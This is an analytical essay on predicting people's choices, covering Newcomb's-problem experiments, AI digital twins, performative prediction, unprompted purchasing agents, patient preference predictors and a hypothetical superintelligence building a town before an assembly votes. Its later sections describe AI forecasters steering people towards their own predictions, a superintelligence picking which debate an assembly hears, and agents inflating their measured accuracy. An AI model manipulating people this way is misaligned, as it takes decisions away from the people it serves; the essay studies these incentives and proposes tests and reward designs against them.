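Naito and Shirado did not measure the other belief, that people will do what they expect to do, but inferred it by fitting statistical models to the choices. A model in which everyone treats their choice as evidence of what is in the box fitted better than one in which everyone treats the contents as settled. The best-fitting model allowed some people to reason each way, in proportions that could differ between the AI and random groups. In that model, an estimated 68% of people treated their choice as evidence when the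 predictor was an AI, compared with 44% when it was a random generator. But these estimates were imprecise, and the probability that the share was higher with an AI was only 82.6%, short of the conventional 95%. The data therefore show fairly clearly that something besides belief in the predictor's accuracy affected people's choices, but much less clearly that it was the second half of predictive binding.

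Participants' other characteristics explained little about their choices. People who took one box tended to be more willing to take risks and to know more about AI, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain why they did so. Participants' views on free will and determinism had no detectable connection with their choice.

### Believing a forecast about oneself

Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, asked 238 people to play a simulated investment game and answer questions about astrology and personality. Everyone then read forecasts of how they would invest in future, supposedly from three sources: an AI's analysis of their play, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had invented all of the forecasts, and gave flattering ones to half of the participants and unfavourable ones to the other half. Participants credited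 the AI with 62% accuracy without seeing any evidence that it could predict them.

People found the AI's forecasts convincing, typically rating their validity 5.1 out of 7 when the forecasts were flattering. Astrology scored about two-thirds of a point lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable forecasts scored 1.2 points lower than flattering ones, close to the middle of the scale, so people seem to have judged the forecasts partly by whether they liked them.

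People who believed the AI's forecasts also tended to believe the astrological ones. Belief in the AI was stronger among people with paranormal beliefs and among those with a positive attitude to AI, but it did not vary significantly with scores for reflective thinking. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, people's feelings about AI had no detectable connection with whether they took one box, which is another sign that believing in a forecaster is different from giving up money because of it.

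### Earlier experiments with Newcomb's problem

Researchers had tried Newcomb's problem on the public long before they could plausibly present an AI as the predictor. The results vary widely:

| Experiment | People counted | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
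| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | 92 | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, AI groups in the first two studies | 401 | 43% |

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which reviews the older experiments and adds two new ones, points out that some of MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that worked from an existing database, but most people still took one box.

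In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky attribute this result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence what is already in the box, although they wouldn't say that it could. They also connect Newcomb's problem with a more general failure to reason through the consequences of a choice. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), a report on the same research, describes this failure in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the choice between the twins. Many people compete when they know that the other player has competed, and also when they know that the other player has cooperated, yet they cooperate when they don't know what the other player has done. Tversky argues that people facing uncertainty are often reluctant to work out what they would do in each case. Similarly, a one-boxer may never have considered separately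 what they would do if they knew the box was full and if they knew it was empty.

The experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* support this explanation. Participants imagined a game show where a machine with no errors in two million predictions had already paid $1 million into their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse $1,000. In the first experiment, 85% refused the $1,000, compared with 34% in the second.

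The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence saying that the machine based its prediction on information it had collected before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The questions in the first experiment covered only the cases where the machine was right, while those in the second were meant to cover the cases where it was wrong as well. The researchers think the change to the questions was probably the most important, because it drew attention to the fact that the million is either in the account or not, whatever the person does. They can't be sure, since they made all three changes at once. They also excluded more than two-thirds of the participants in each experiment, and most of those left had followed the instructions and answered every question correctly.

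Their own explanation is that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as cause and effect, often without noticing. Someone reading the kitchen log would make the same mistake by concluding that asking for coffee fills the pot. This explanation fits the game show, with its perfect machine, better than Naito and Shirado's boxes, where people thought the AI was right only 62% of the time.

### Why these choices can't settle the question

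*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* rejects the premise of the argument that, because most people take one box, we have some reason to accept a theory that recommends it. A few changes to the procedure turned a large majority for one box into a large majority for both. One-boxing also doesn't reveal which theory a person holds. Someone who takes one box because they mistakenly think their choice puts the money in it is doing what causal decision theory would recommend if they were right.

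Naito and Shirado's findings are about people's beliefs and how they act on them. Many people give up a guaranteed dollar when told that an AI has predicted their choice, even though they are given no reason to think it can. Whether the outcome depends on their choice is determined by how the boxes are filled, and people can be wrong about this. In this study, the researchers made the contents of Box B independent of both the participant's choice and their decision rule. A real forecaster would base its forecast on the person's decision rule, so the rule would affect what was in the box.

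Repeating the experiment with a forecaster that really was accurate wouldn't settle the dispute either. As with Newcomb's boxes, causal and evidential decision theorists can already agree on what one-boxers and two-boxers would win on average, and on what each choice would win if a coin toss determined it after the boxes were filled. They disagree about which of these results a person should use when deciding, and counting how many people take one box wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

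## AI models of individual people, used to decide before or instead of asking them

The AI in Naito and Shirado's experiments made no real forecasts, but researchers and companies now build AI models of particular people to make real ones. They usually give a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a record of what one person has said or done and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Many call the result a *digital twin*. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the company simile.ai raised $100 million in February 2026 to help predict human behaviour.

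Anyone with an AI model of a person could act on its predictions before that person chooses, or without asking them at all. The outcome depends on the person's decision rule only if the model reflects something specific to them. A forecast based on people in general would be the same whatever rule that person followed.

### What a two-hour interview can predict

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played economic games for real money. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, then read each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict.

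The model's answers matched the person's on 72.8% of the survey questions. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5% of the time. Always predicting the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and a model given only demographic facts such as age, race and political party was right 60.4% of the time.

An earlier version of this work became known for its score of 85%, which was the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. By that method, the new score is 92%, but always predicting the most common answer would score 75% without distinguishing between people. It is more informative to measure the model's improvement over that baseline. The model covers 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between the baseline's accuracy and people's own consistency, or about two-thirds. Another model, which also trained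 on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2%.

The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices changed by 0.21 when they played again. The games are more like the choices in earlier sections than the survey is, because participants played for money and one game was the prisoner's dilemma. Park and colleagues found that the model tended to predict that people would maximise their earnings more than they did.

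### Predicting a person or predicting the average

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each and built an AI twin of each person from most of the answers. They used the twins to predict the remaining answers, which came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of prices. They scored each prediction by subtracting its error, as a percentage of the scale's range, from 100%. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%.

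For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The twins scored 74.8%. The same language model scored 74.6% when it was given only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 73.4% when it was given no information about them.

| What the model predicted | Baseline | Model with personal data | People repeating their own answers |
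|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Economic games, closeness | 72% (average choice) | 71% | 79% |
| Judgement and price questions, closeness | 59.2% (random guess) | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| 164 outcomes in new studies, closeness | 73.4% (same model, no personal data) | 74.8% | Not measured |

Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins ranked people on each question, using a correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the match is perfect. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic facts alone. A model can improve its ranking without getting closer to people's answers. If two people give scores of 2 and 4, forecasting 3 for both is off by one point each time. Forecasting 3 and 5 is off by the same amount but puts the two people in the right order.

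*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates knowledge of people in general from knowledge of the individual by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it at 85, the deviation is 25. In four public datasets, language models' forecasts explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. Predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison favours the average somewhat, because the average is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which the language models mostly didn't have.

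When participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted, so inconsistent answers don't fully explain why the deviations were hard to predict. Most of this stable part was specific to the question. For example, one person may like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10%.

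Good results for groups are therefore weak evidence that a system can predict individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time without interviews or training records from individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling forecasts among participants would match them to the wrong people but could still reproduce the average answer, the spread of answers and the effect of an experiment.

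The survey results from Park and colleagues look much better than this, perhaps partly because they used a newer model. The choice of questions probably matters too. Their model had each person's answers to other questions in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies. Ahn and colleagues found that a model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part on questions about which policies people support, but less than 1% on most other questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German survey with more than 900 questions and predicted other answers in the same survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. A model seems to do best when it already has the person's answers to similar questions, just as the kitchen assistant had months of breakfast choices to work from.

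### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts each choice from the instructions and from what the person has already done in the same session. The researchers tested it on people left out of the training data and measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually choose. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. Specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (about 57%), and Llama, the language model Centaur was built on, scored 0.58 (about 56%).

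Centaur's training data included little about what makes one person different from another. A later study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such information helps, using experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling a model someone's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to how well it predicted their choices. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant also made it worse at predicting people.

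Models trained on data about individuals can predict people's behaviour better than general models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaire answers, personal writing and experiments. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, its average accuracy in predicting individuals was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. But when Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models in *BehaviorBench*, they found that the best at predicting individuals weren't always the best at reproducing the spread of behaviour in a population.

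All these forecasters are far less accurate than the 99%-accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem. On the survey questions, even a forecaster that knew exactly what someone thought two weeks earlier would be right only about 80% of the time. One that could read the person's state just before they answered might do better.

### Forecasts that change what people do

The studies above kept the forecasts away from the people they were about. Outside research, companies and institutions usually act on forecasts, and this can change the behaviour they are predicting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts *performative*. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers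 fill it. Some participants in the previous section fulfilled a forecast because they believed it, but borrowers and drivers don't have to know that anyone has made a forecast about them.

A forecasting model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have predicted better on the data that arise while it is in use. Let Error(*f*, *g*) be the average error of model *f* on the data that arise when people act on model *g*. Then a model *s* is stable if:

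Error(*s*, *s*) ≤ Error(*f*, *s*) for every model *f*

If developers retrain a stable model on the new data, they get the same model back, so it is a fixed point, like the forecasts in the transparent boxes that come true after the person sees them. A stable model need not be the best one to use. A model *b* is best, or *performatively optimal*, if Error(*b*, *b*) ≤ Error(*f*, *f*) for every model *f*, where each model is judged on the data that its own use produces.

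Suppose a video service offers one viewer a cooking video and a football video on each visit. It predicts which one the viewer will click and puts that one at the top. On 70% of visits, the viewer clicks whatever is at the top. On the other 30%, they look at both and choose the one they want, which is cooking 60% of the time and football 40%.

| Video at the top | Clicks on cooking | Clicks on football | Accuracy of the forecast |
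|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by coin toss | 53% | 47% | 53% at best |
| Always cooking, as forecast | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Always football, as forecast | 18% | 82% | 82% |

Both forecasts are stable. If the service starts by forecasting football, its records show the viewer choosing football 82% of the time, so retraining produces the same forecast. The viewer mildly prefers cooking, and forecasting cooking would be more accurate, but the records don't show this. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

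They also distinguish two ways for a forecaster to be accurate, *learning* what people are like and *steering* them towards what it forecasts. Here, learning the viewer's preference raises accuracy from 50% to 53%, and putting the forecast video at the top adds another 35 points, for a total of 88%. That figure therefore greatly overstates how predictable the viewer was. To measure the viewer's predictability, the service could set the order by coin flip on some visits while still recording its forecast. Like the silent trials in the brain-computer duel, this would test the forecast without letting it affect the choice.

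What the viewer watches still depends entirely on what they click. If they had clicked football when the service predicted cooking, football would have played. The service affects the outcome by influencing the choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor fixes the contents of the box and the person's choice can't change them.

A forecaster that tries only to be accurate can have a reason to exaggerate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but the example also works for clicks. Suppose a service gives each video a score, its forecast of the chance that viewers will click, and shows videos with higher scores more prominently. At a score of 50%, viewers click 60% of the time, and each extra point on the score adds 0.2 points to the click rate. If the service raises the score to 60% to match, viewers click 62% of the time. If it then raises the score to 62%, they click 62.4% of the time.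 If it keeps adjusting, the score approaches 62.5%, where it is stable because it equals the click rate.

But a score of 66.7% has a slightly lower average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, even though viewers then click only 63.3% of the time. The inflated score leads more viewers to click, and a choice is easier to predict when more people choose the same way. This reduces the error by more than the 3.4-point overestimate adds to it.

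Accuracy figures from commercial systems are therefore hard to interpret. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of research on predicting patients' preferences, mentions that advertising algorithms can sometimes exceed 95% accuracy. As with the mouse-tracking forecasts, a high figure may only reflect how common one choice, such as not clicking, is. And if a company uses its forecasts to decide what people see, some of the accuracy may come from steering their choices.

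### Agents that buy and send things unprompted

By late 2026, consumers could subscribe to personal AI agents that send email and make purchases without being asked. The agent's prediction of what its owner would choose replaces the owner's own choice, at least until the owner notices what the agent has done.

Whether the owner's choice still matters depends on what the agent has done. The owner can delete a drafted email with no further effect, but a correction to a sent email may arrive after the recipient has read the original. The owner can usually cancel an order for printer paper before it ships, or return it afterwards, which takes some time and postage. The owner can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. The owner also has to find out in time, because a returnable purchase becomes final when the return period ends.

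Agents of this kind can also overestimate how accurately they predict their owners' choices. Suppose the owner would have chosen 60% of what an agent buys, and returns only half of the rest because returning things is a nuisance. The owner then keeps 80% of the purchases. If the agent counts every item kept as a correct prediction, it will calculate its accuracy as 80% instead of 60%, and may buy more as a result.

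An agent could instead ask when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a twin that answered survey questions on behalf of paid online workers when its confidence was above 75%, and otherwise left the questions to the workers. It answered 51.1% of the questions, and those answers differed from the workers' own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. An error of that size may be tolerable in a survey, but a decision to buy a ticket can't be slightly wrong. A sensible threshold would also depend on whether the action can be revised, so 75% confidence might be enough to draft an email but not to send it.

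### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a patient can neither choose a treatment nor object to one, someone else, often a close relative, has to decide for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for doing so. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and *best interests* means choosing what would be best for the patient overall. Most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. According to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, decisions by estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed representatives are often no better than chance.

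Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and what they would want in hypothetical medical situations. When a patient couldn't decide, a statistical model would compare them with people who shared characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education, and estimate which treatment the patient would most likely want.

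*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a common objection that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values and not broad correlations in the population. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a personalised version, known as the P4. Developers would further train a language model on data from the individual patient, such as their social media posts. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would prefer, to help the people who have to decide.

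Using a model instead of asking the patient removes the choice from the kitchen diagram. The patient's decision rule leads to the forecast, the forecast leads to the treatment, and the patient never makes a request. We can't test whether the treatment depends on the patient's choice by changing the choice, because there isn't one. We can only ask whether the treatment would have been different if the patient's rule had been different.

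Two predictors can be equally accurate even if only one of them distinguishes between patients who want different things. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain condition would want an operation. A predictor that recommends the operation for everyone is right 70% of the time. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) that is right about 70% of the patients who would want the operation and 70% of those who wouldn't is also right 70% of the time.

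| | Patient would want the operation | Patient would refuse it | Effect of the patient's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend it for everyone | 100% get it | 100% get it | 0 points |
| P4, equally accurate for both groups | 70% get it | 30% get it | 40 points |

With the uniform recommendation, what patients would have wanted does not affect what happens to them. A predictor that uses age and religion has the same defect among patients who share both. It would give two devout 80-year-olds of the same religion the same recommendation even if they had opposite views about surgery. The objection about the patient's own values is then, more precisely, that the original predictor could match many patients' wishes without responding to any particular patient's.

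The P4 improves on this only if the model uses what it knows about the individual, and the evidence from digital twins is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that twins with a person's full record answered much more like twins with only demographic facts than like the person. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic forecast. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but protects against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. A P4 with the same bias would consent to treatment for many patients who would have refused it.

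Critics can also argue that a P4 would be weakest where people need it most. Relatives can follow a patient's clearly stated view of a treatment without a model, and if the patient has left nothing relevant, the model has to fall back on averages. But many patients fall between these extremes. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained a direct answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A P4 could help in such cases by connecting remarks that a distressed relative might not think of or might never have heard.

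It would be hard to check whether a P4 was right about a particular patient. Researchers could test it on people who can answer, but someone imagining a serious illness may choose differently from someone who has it. They could also ask patients who recover, but those who survived because of an operation may have come to approve of it, and anyone who died without one can't say they would have wanted it. A model that learned from these reports could become stable in the same way as the video service, with records that seem to confirm whatever it recommends.

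The question "What would the patient have chosen?" also doesn't specify which facts about the patient to hold fixed. For someone unconscious after an accident, we can imagine them awake with the same injuries and the same values. Imagining someone with advanced dementia as able to decide means imagining them without much of the condition that the decision is about. A P4 trained on data from before the illness would predict what the earlier person would have chosen for the later one. A more accurate prediction wouldn't settle the ethical question of whether the earlier person's wishes should prevail.

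A further objection is that respecting someone's autonomy means letting them make decisions, and a correct guess is no substitute. The patient has indeed decided nothing, and as Hieronymi's distinction between "Will I?" and "Shall I?" suggests, somebody else must still decide after forecasting what the patient would decide. Under substituted judgment, though, the patient's own decision isn't available, and the alternative to the model's guess is usually a relative's. If the P4 is more accurate than relatives are, both for patients who would want the treatment and for those who would refuse it, following it makes the treatment depend more on the patient's rule. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics by supporters of the P4, accepts that some of the concerns have weight but denies that they show nobody should develop one.

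People could regain a real choice by deciding, while they are well, whether doctors may use a P4 for them, and by correcting its answers to sample cases. These choices would affect their later treatment through ordinary cause and effect. The corrections would also give the model the most helpful kind of information, which is about the questions it is likely to face.

If a patient may regain the ability to decide, doctors can also prefer treatments that leave the decision open. A patient put on a ventilator because a P4 predicted they would want it may later be able to ask doctors to stop, although the days on the machine can't be undone. But if doctors withdraw life support because the P4 predicts a refusal, the patient will never be able to correct the prediction.

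## A superintelligence that acts before people choose

Suppose a region needs a new town, and an assembly will vote in a year on whether to build it by the river or on the hill. A superintelligence forecasts that the assembly will choose the river, and it starts building there at once. The example treats the assembly as a single chooser with a single decision rule, although members of real assemblies disagree. The site is remote, and the members don't find out about the construction until they have voted.

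### Four designs

Whether the vote still matters depends on how the superintelligence works. In the simplest design, it never looks at the vote, so the town is like the final pot of coffee. If the assembly had voted for the hill after exactly the same year, the town would still be by the river. If the assembly's decision rule had favored the hill, the town would have been built there, provided the forecast picked up the difference. A forecast based on the members' ages and occupations, for example, would miss a change in how they weigh the risk of floods.

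A second design rebuilds the town if the vote differs from the forecast. If the vote alone had been different, the members would have got their hill town, but later, and the trees by the river would still be gone. With a different rule, the superintelligence would most likely have built on the hill first.

The second design works less well if the members know that construction has already begun. Suppose each plan costs $200 million and half of the river town is built by the day of the vote. Finishing it would cost another $100 million, while building on the hill would cost $200 million. Members who would have preferred the hill at equal cost could now reasonably vote for the river, and the forecast would come true because of the early construction.

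In the third design, the superintelligence picks what the assembly hears. Suppose the year's debate could go 20 ways, depending on which reports and speakers reach the members. The assembly would vote for the hill after 14 of these debates and for the river after the other six. The superintelligence has forecast a vote for the river, so it arranges one of those six debates.

Suppose the superintelligence also promises to rebuild the town if the vote goes the other way. It can promise this safely because it will never have to rebuild. If the vote alone had been different, the town would have moved to the hill, so by that test the vote determines the town's location. But a different rule would hardly have mattered. If an assembly would vote for the river after only one of the 20 debates, the superintelligence would arrange that debate, and the town would still be by the river. It would fail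 only if the assembly preferred the hill after all 20.

The fourth design forecasts by running a detailed model that reasons as the assembly would, and builds whatever the model chooses. If the real vote alone had been different, the town would have stayed where it was, unless this design also rebuilds. A different rule would have changed the town, and more reliably than in the first design, because a faithful model would reproduce even a small change in how members think about floods. Functional decision theorists would say that the assembly settles the model's conclusion along with its own. Even without that assumption, the town depends on the rule the assembly had when the superintelligence made the model, but not on any later change of mind.

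| Design | If only the vote had been different | If the decision rule had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the vote | Same town | Different town, if the forecast picked up the change |
| Rebuilds after a different vote | Different town, finished later | Different town |
| Picks what the assembly hears, and would rebuild | Different town, finished later | Nearly always the same town |
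| Runs a detailed model of the assembly | Same town | Different town |

### The comparison with physics

The forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, by Vladimir Nesov, argues that a superintelligence doesn't make human decisions unnecessary, any more than the laws of physics do. When members of a group vote, physics already carries out everything they do, down to the movement of each hand, and the members still decide. A superintelligence that knows their decision in advance, or carries it out for them without telling them, plays the same role as physics and takes away no more of their influence.

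Nesov's earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), compares such a superintelligence to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a computer. The program's meaning still determines what the computer does, even if someone has deleted the original text. Similarly, a superintelligence might work out the assembly's decision faster than the assembly can, but the decision would still be the assembly's.

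According to Nesov, the threat to people's influence is that a superintelligence could reshape them. If it rewrites someone's brain, or subtly manipulates them into becoming someone else, the decisions that follow aren't legitimately theirs.

The comparison with physics suits the first and fourth designs, where the town follows the assembly's rule, but not the third. One commenter on the 2024 post objects that a superintelligence that controls the context of a decision can produce any decision, so the immediate cause of the act is still inside the person but the ultimate cause isn't. As the table shows, the superintelligence in the third design cancels out differences in the assembly's rule that would otherwise have changed the town. If the assembly had weighed floods differently, the superintelligence would have sent it a different set of speakers to bring the vote back to the river, which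 physics would not have done.

Nesov replies that someone under such strong manipulation is in a sense no longer present, so the case doesn't show a person losing control of decisions that are still theirs. Another commenter is puzzled by this, because a person who obeys everything a cult leader tells them has still chosen to obey, and can stop. The commenter also asks why the argument wouldn't rule out ordinary help from other people as well. A superintelligence might introduce two well-matched people by having a self-driving taxi bump into one of their cars, which seems much like a friend seating them together at dinner. There may be no clear answer to whether the manipulated person is "still there", but it is usually clearer whether the manipulator would have adjusted its efforts to get the same result from a different person.

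Even if the town follows the assembly's rule, the assembly may not have decided much. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects that AIs may leave humanity a good life but only a tiny share of the universe's resources. People could then make all their own decisions within that share. The assembly's members would choose between the river and the hill, but AIs would already have decided that there would be only one town.

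### Why a forecaster might steer

Developers could end up with the third design without intending it. If chance decided which of the 20 debates took place, the best forecast would be the hill, which would be right 70% of the time. A superintelligence that picks the debate can be right every time. If its developers reward it only for accuracy, steering the assembly raises its accuracy by 30 percentage points, and it has no reason to prefer the plan that the members would usually choose.

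*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which choose what people see online and can benefit from making users more predictable. The short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is also about this incentive. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the story's forecasting system is meant to maximise accuracy but ends up interfering with the world, partly by nudging people towards predictability.

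Members might hope to protect themselves by defying any forecast they see. In a 2024 post, Nesov considers a superintelligence that shows someone a formal proof of what they are going to do. The person can ignore the proof and act otherwise, which would mean the proof was never correct. Only people who defer to such proofs would act because of them. But commenters point out that a superintelligence with its own aim wouldn't need to show the members a proof. It could start from the vote it wanted and work out what members would have to hear to cast it. One commenter compares this to boiling a kettle, which people can do without directing each bit of the water.

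*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a definition that could be used to test for steering even if the members don't notice it. A recommender tampers with its users if it sometimes acts differently from how it would have learned to act in a world where its recommendations couldn't change their preferences. In the town's case, the test is whether the superintelligence would have picked the same speakers if no speaker could change what the members wanted. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a similar test to tell whether something adapts its behaviour for the sake of an effect. A mouse adjusts its route to how slippery the floor is, but would stop adjusting if its position no longer affected whether it found cheese. Both tests require someone to retrain or rerun the system in an altered world, which is feasible for a small recommender but perhaps not for a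 superintelligence.

Developers could also remove the superintelligence's reason to steer people. *Agent Incentives* (2021) considers a recommender that earns a reward for each click and so has a reason to stir up its users' emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. Developers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Similarly, if developers rewarded the superintelligence for building what the assembly would have chosen at the start of the year, it would have no reason to pick the speakers. But the reward would also ignore anything the members learned during the year, including from an honest new report on floods.

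### Many histories instead of one

If an assembly would vote for the hill after 14 debates but for the river after six, "What would you choose?" has no single answer. Nesov calls this *path dependence*. A computer program's code fully determines how it responds to any input, so a computer that responds differently to the same input isn't running that program. But different events could lead the same person to very different decisions, all of which seem to be theirs, and a superintelligence could choose which of those events happen.

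Nesov proposes looking at all of a person's *hypothetical histories*, the life stories they would have under every possible set of influences. Although each history depends on the events in it, the whole collection depends only on the person, because it covers every possible set of events. Nesov then sets aside the histories in which something rewrites or overpowers the person. Some of the remaining histories would have no superintelligent AI or exceptionally skilled swindler. In others, the person's ability to think would improve gently, with tools for working out what to believe. The person's legitimate decisions are those that the remaining histories together support.

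If all 20 debates were acceptable, a superintelligence following this proposal would build on the hill, because 14 of them lead to that choice. It couldn't change the result by arranging one of the other six, because all 20 count whichever one takes place. The proposal therefore restores the connection between the rule and the town, which the third design breaks. The real vote would have little weight, since it belongs to only one history, and that history includes a superintelligence.

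According to Nesov, a superintelligence also couldn't help with the decision unless people within the histories it imagines asked for help. Too much help would make the result depend on the helper. Nesov concludes that people remain necessary for working out what they would decide. But they might be necessary only as the subject of a calculation, within those imagined histories. Nesov concedes that many readers may find this too transhumanist.

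The greatest difficulty is choosing which histories count. Suppose that in ten of the 14 debates that favour the hill, the owners of the riverside land run a long campaign against building there. If that campaign counts as manipulation, only four acceptable debates favour the hill, and the river wins by six to four. Whoever decides which histories are acceptable can therefore decide where the town goes without influencing any of its members.

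Nesov would leave most such judgements to the person within the histories, so a history is acceptable roughly when the person in it would accept it. This is another fixed point, and there may be more than one. Members might think the campaign was fair if they have lived through it and manipulative if they haven't. The people in each set of histories would then make the judgements that select that set, as with the two stable forecasts in the video service. The proposal makes it harder for a superintelligence to steer people by choosing what happens to them, but the superintelligence could still steer them by choosing among such fixed points.

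### Whether being predictable costs people power

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) are much more worried than Nesov. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they argue that even an AI that does what people intend will tend to reduce people's control over the future, because it can change what they intend. Working out the long-term effects of an action takes a lot of computation, so the easiest way to keep people satisfied may be to make their goals simpler and their behaviour more predictable.

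A forum summary of the paper, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, claims more directly that predicting what an agent will do "decreases the power of that agent over their world". The paper proposes a test, modelled on the Turing test, in which an AI can be said to pre-empt a person's agency once it can predict their future actions with more than, for example, 30% accuracy.

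A fixed threshold of predictive accuracy can't measure whether an assembly's choice still makes a difference. When the assembly chooses between two town plans, a coin toss predicts the choice correctly half the time. Even a perfect forecast takes nothing from the assembly if the superintelligence neither reveals it nor acts on it. Prediction and manipulation can each happen without the other. An advertiser can change people's minds with a poster shown to everyone, without predicting what any of them will do.

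Whether people lose power by being predictable depends on how the forecaster uses its predictions. The laboratory mice that played against a computer got less water when they were predictable, because the computer always picked the side opposite the one it expected them to choose. In the second design, predictability lets the assembly get its town sooner, and the assembly can still change the town afterward.

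Mitelut and colleagues are right, though, about the narrower point that people whom a detailed model describes well are exposed to whoever controls it, even while its owner behaves well. To arrange one of the six debates that lead to the river, the superintelligence has to know how the assembly would respond to each debate. It has this power if it can forecast the vote under every set of conditions, rather than just one, and can also choose the conditions. A detailed model made for the fourth design would provide the forecasts that the third design needs.

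The members couldn't tell from their own sense of being in control whether the superintelligence had influenced their vote. According to one theory that Mitelut and colleagues review, the brain predicts the result of an action, and people feel in control when the prediction matches what happens. Members who vote for the river and get it would therefore feel in control even if the superintelligence had picked their speakers.

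In the paper's simulations, a simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. How much the person values each option drifts at random. An AI recommends an option and slightly raises its value, by as little as 1/200 of the size of the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the person almost always chooses the same option. A probable reason is that random changes partly cancel out while steady pushes add up. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value has typically moved about 100 from where it started, whereas 10,000 pushes of 1/200 in the same direction move it 50.

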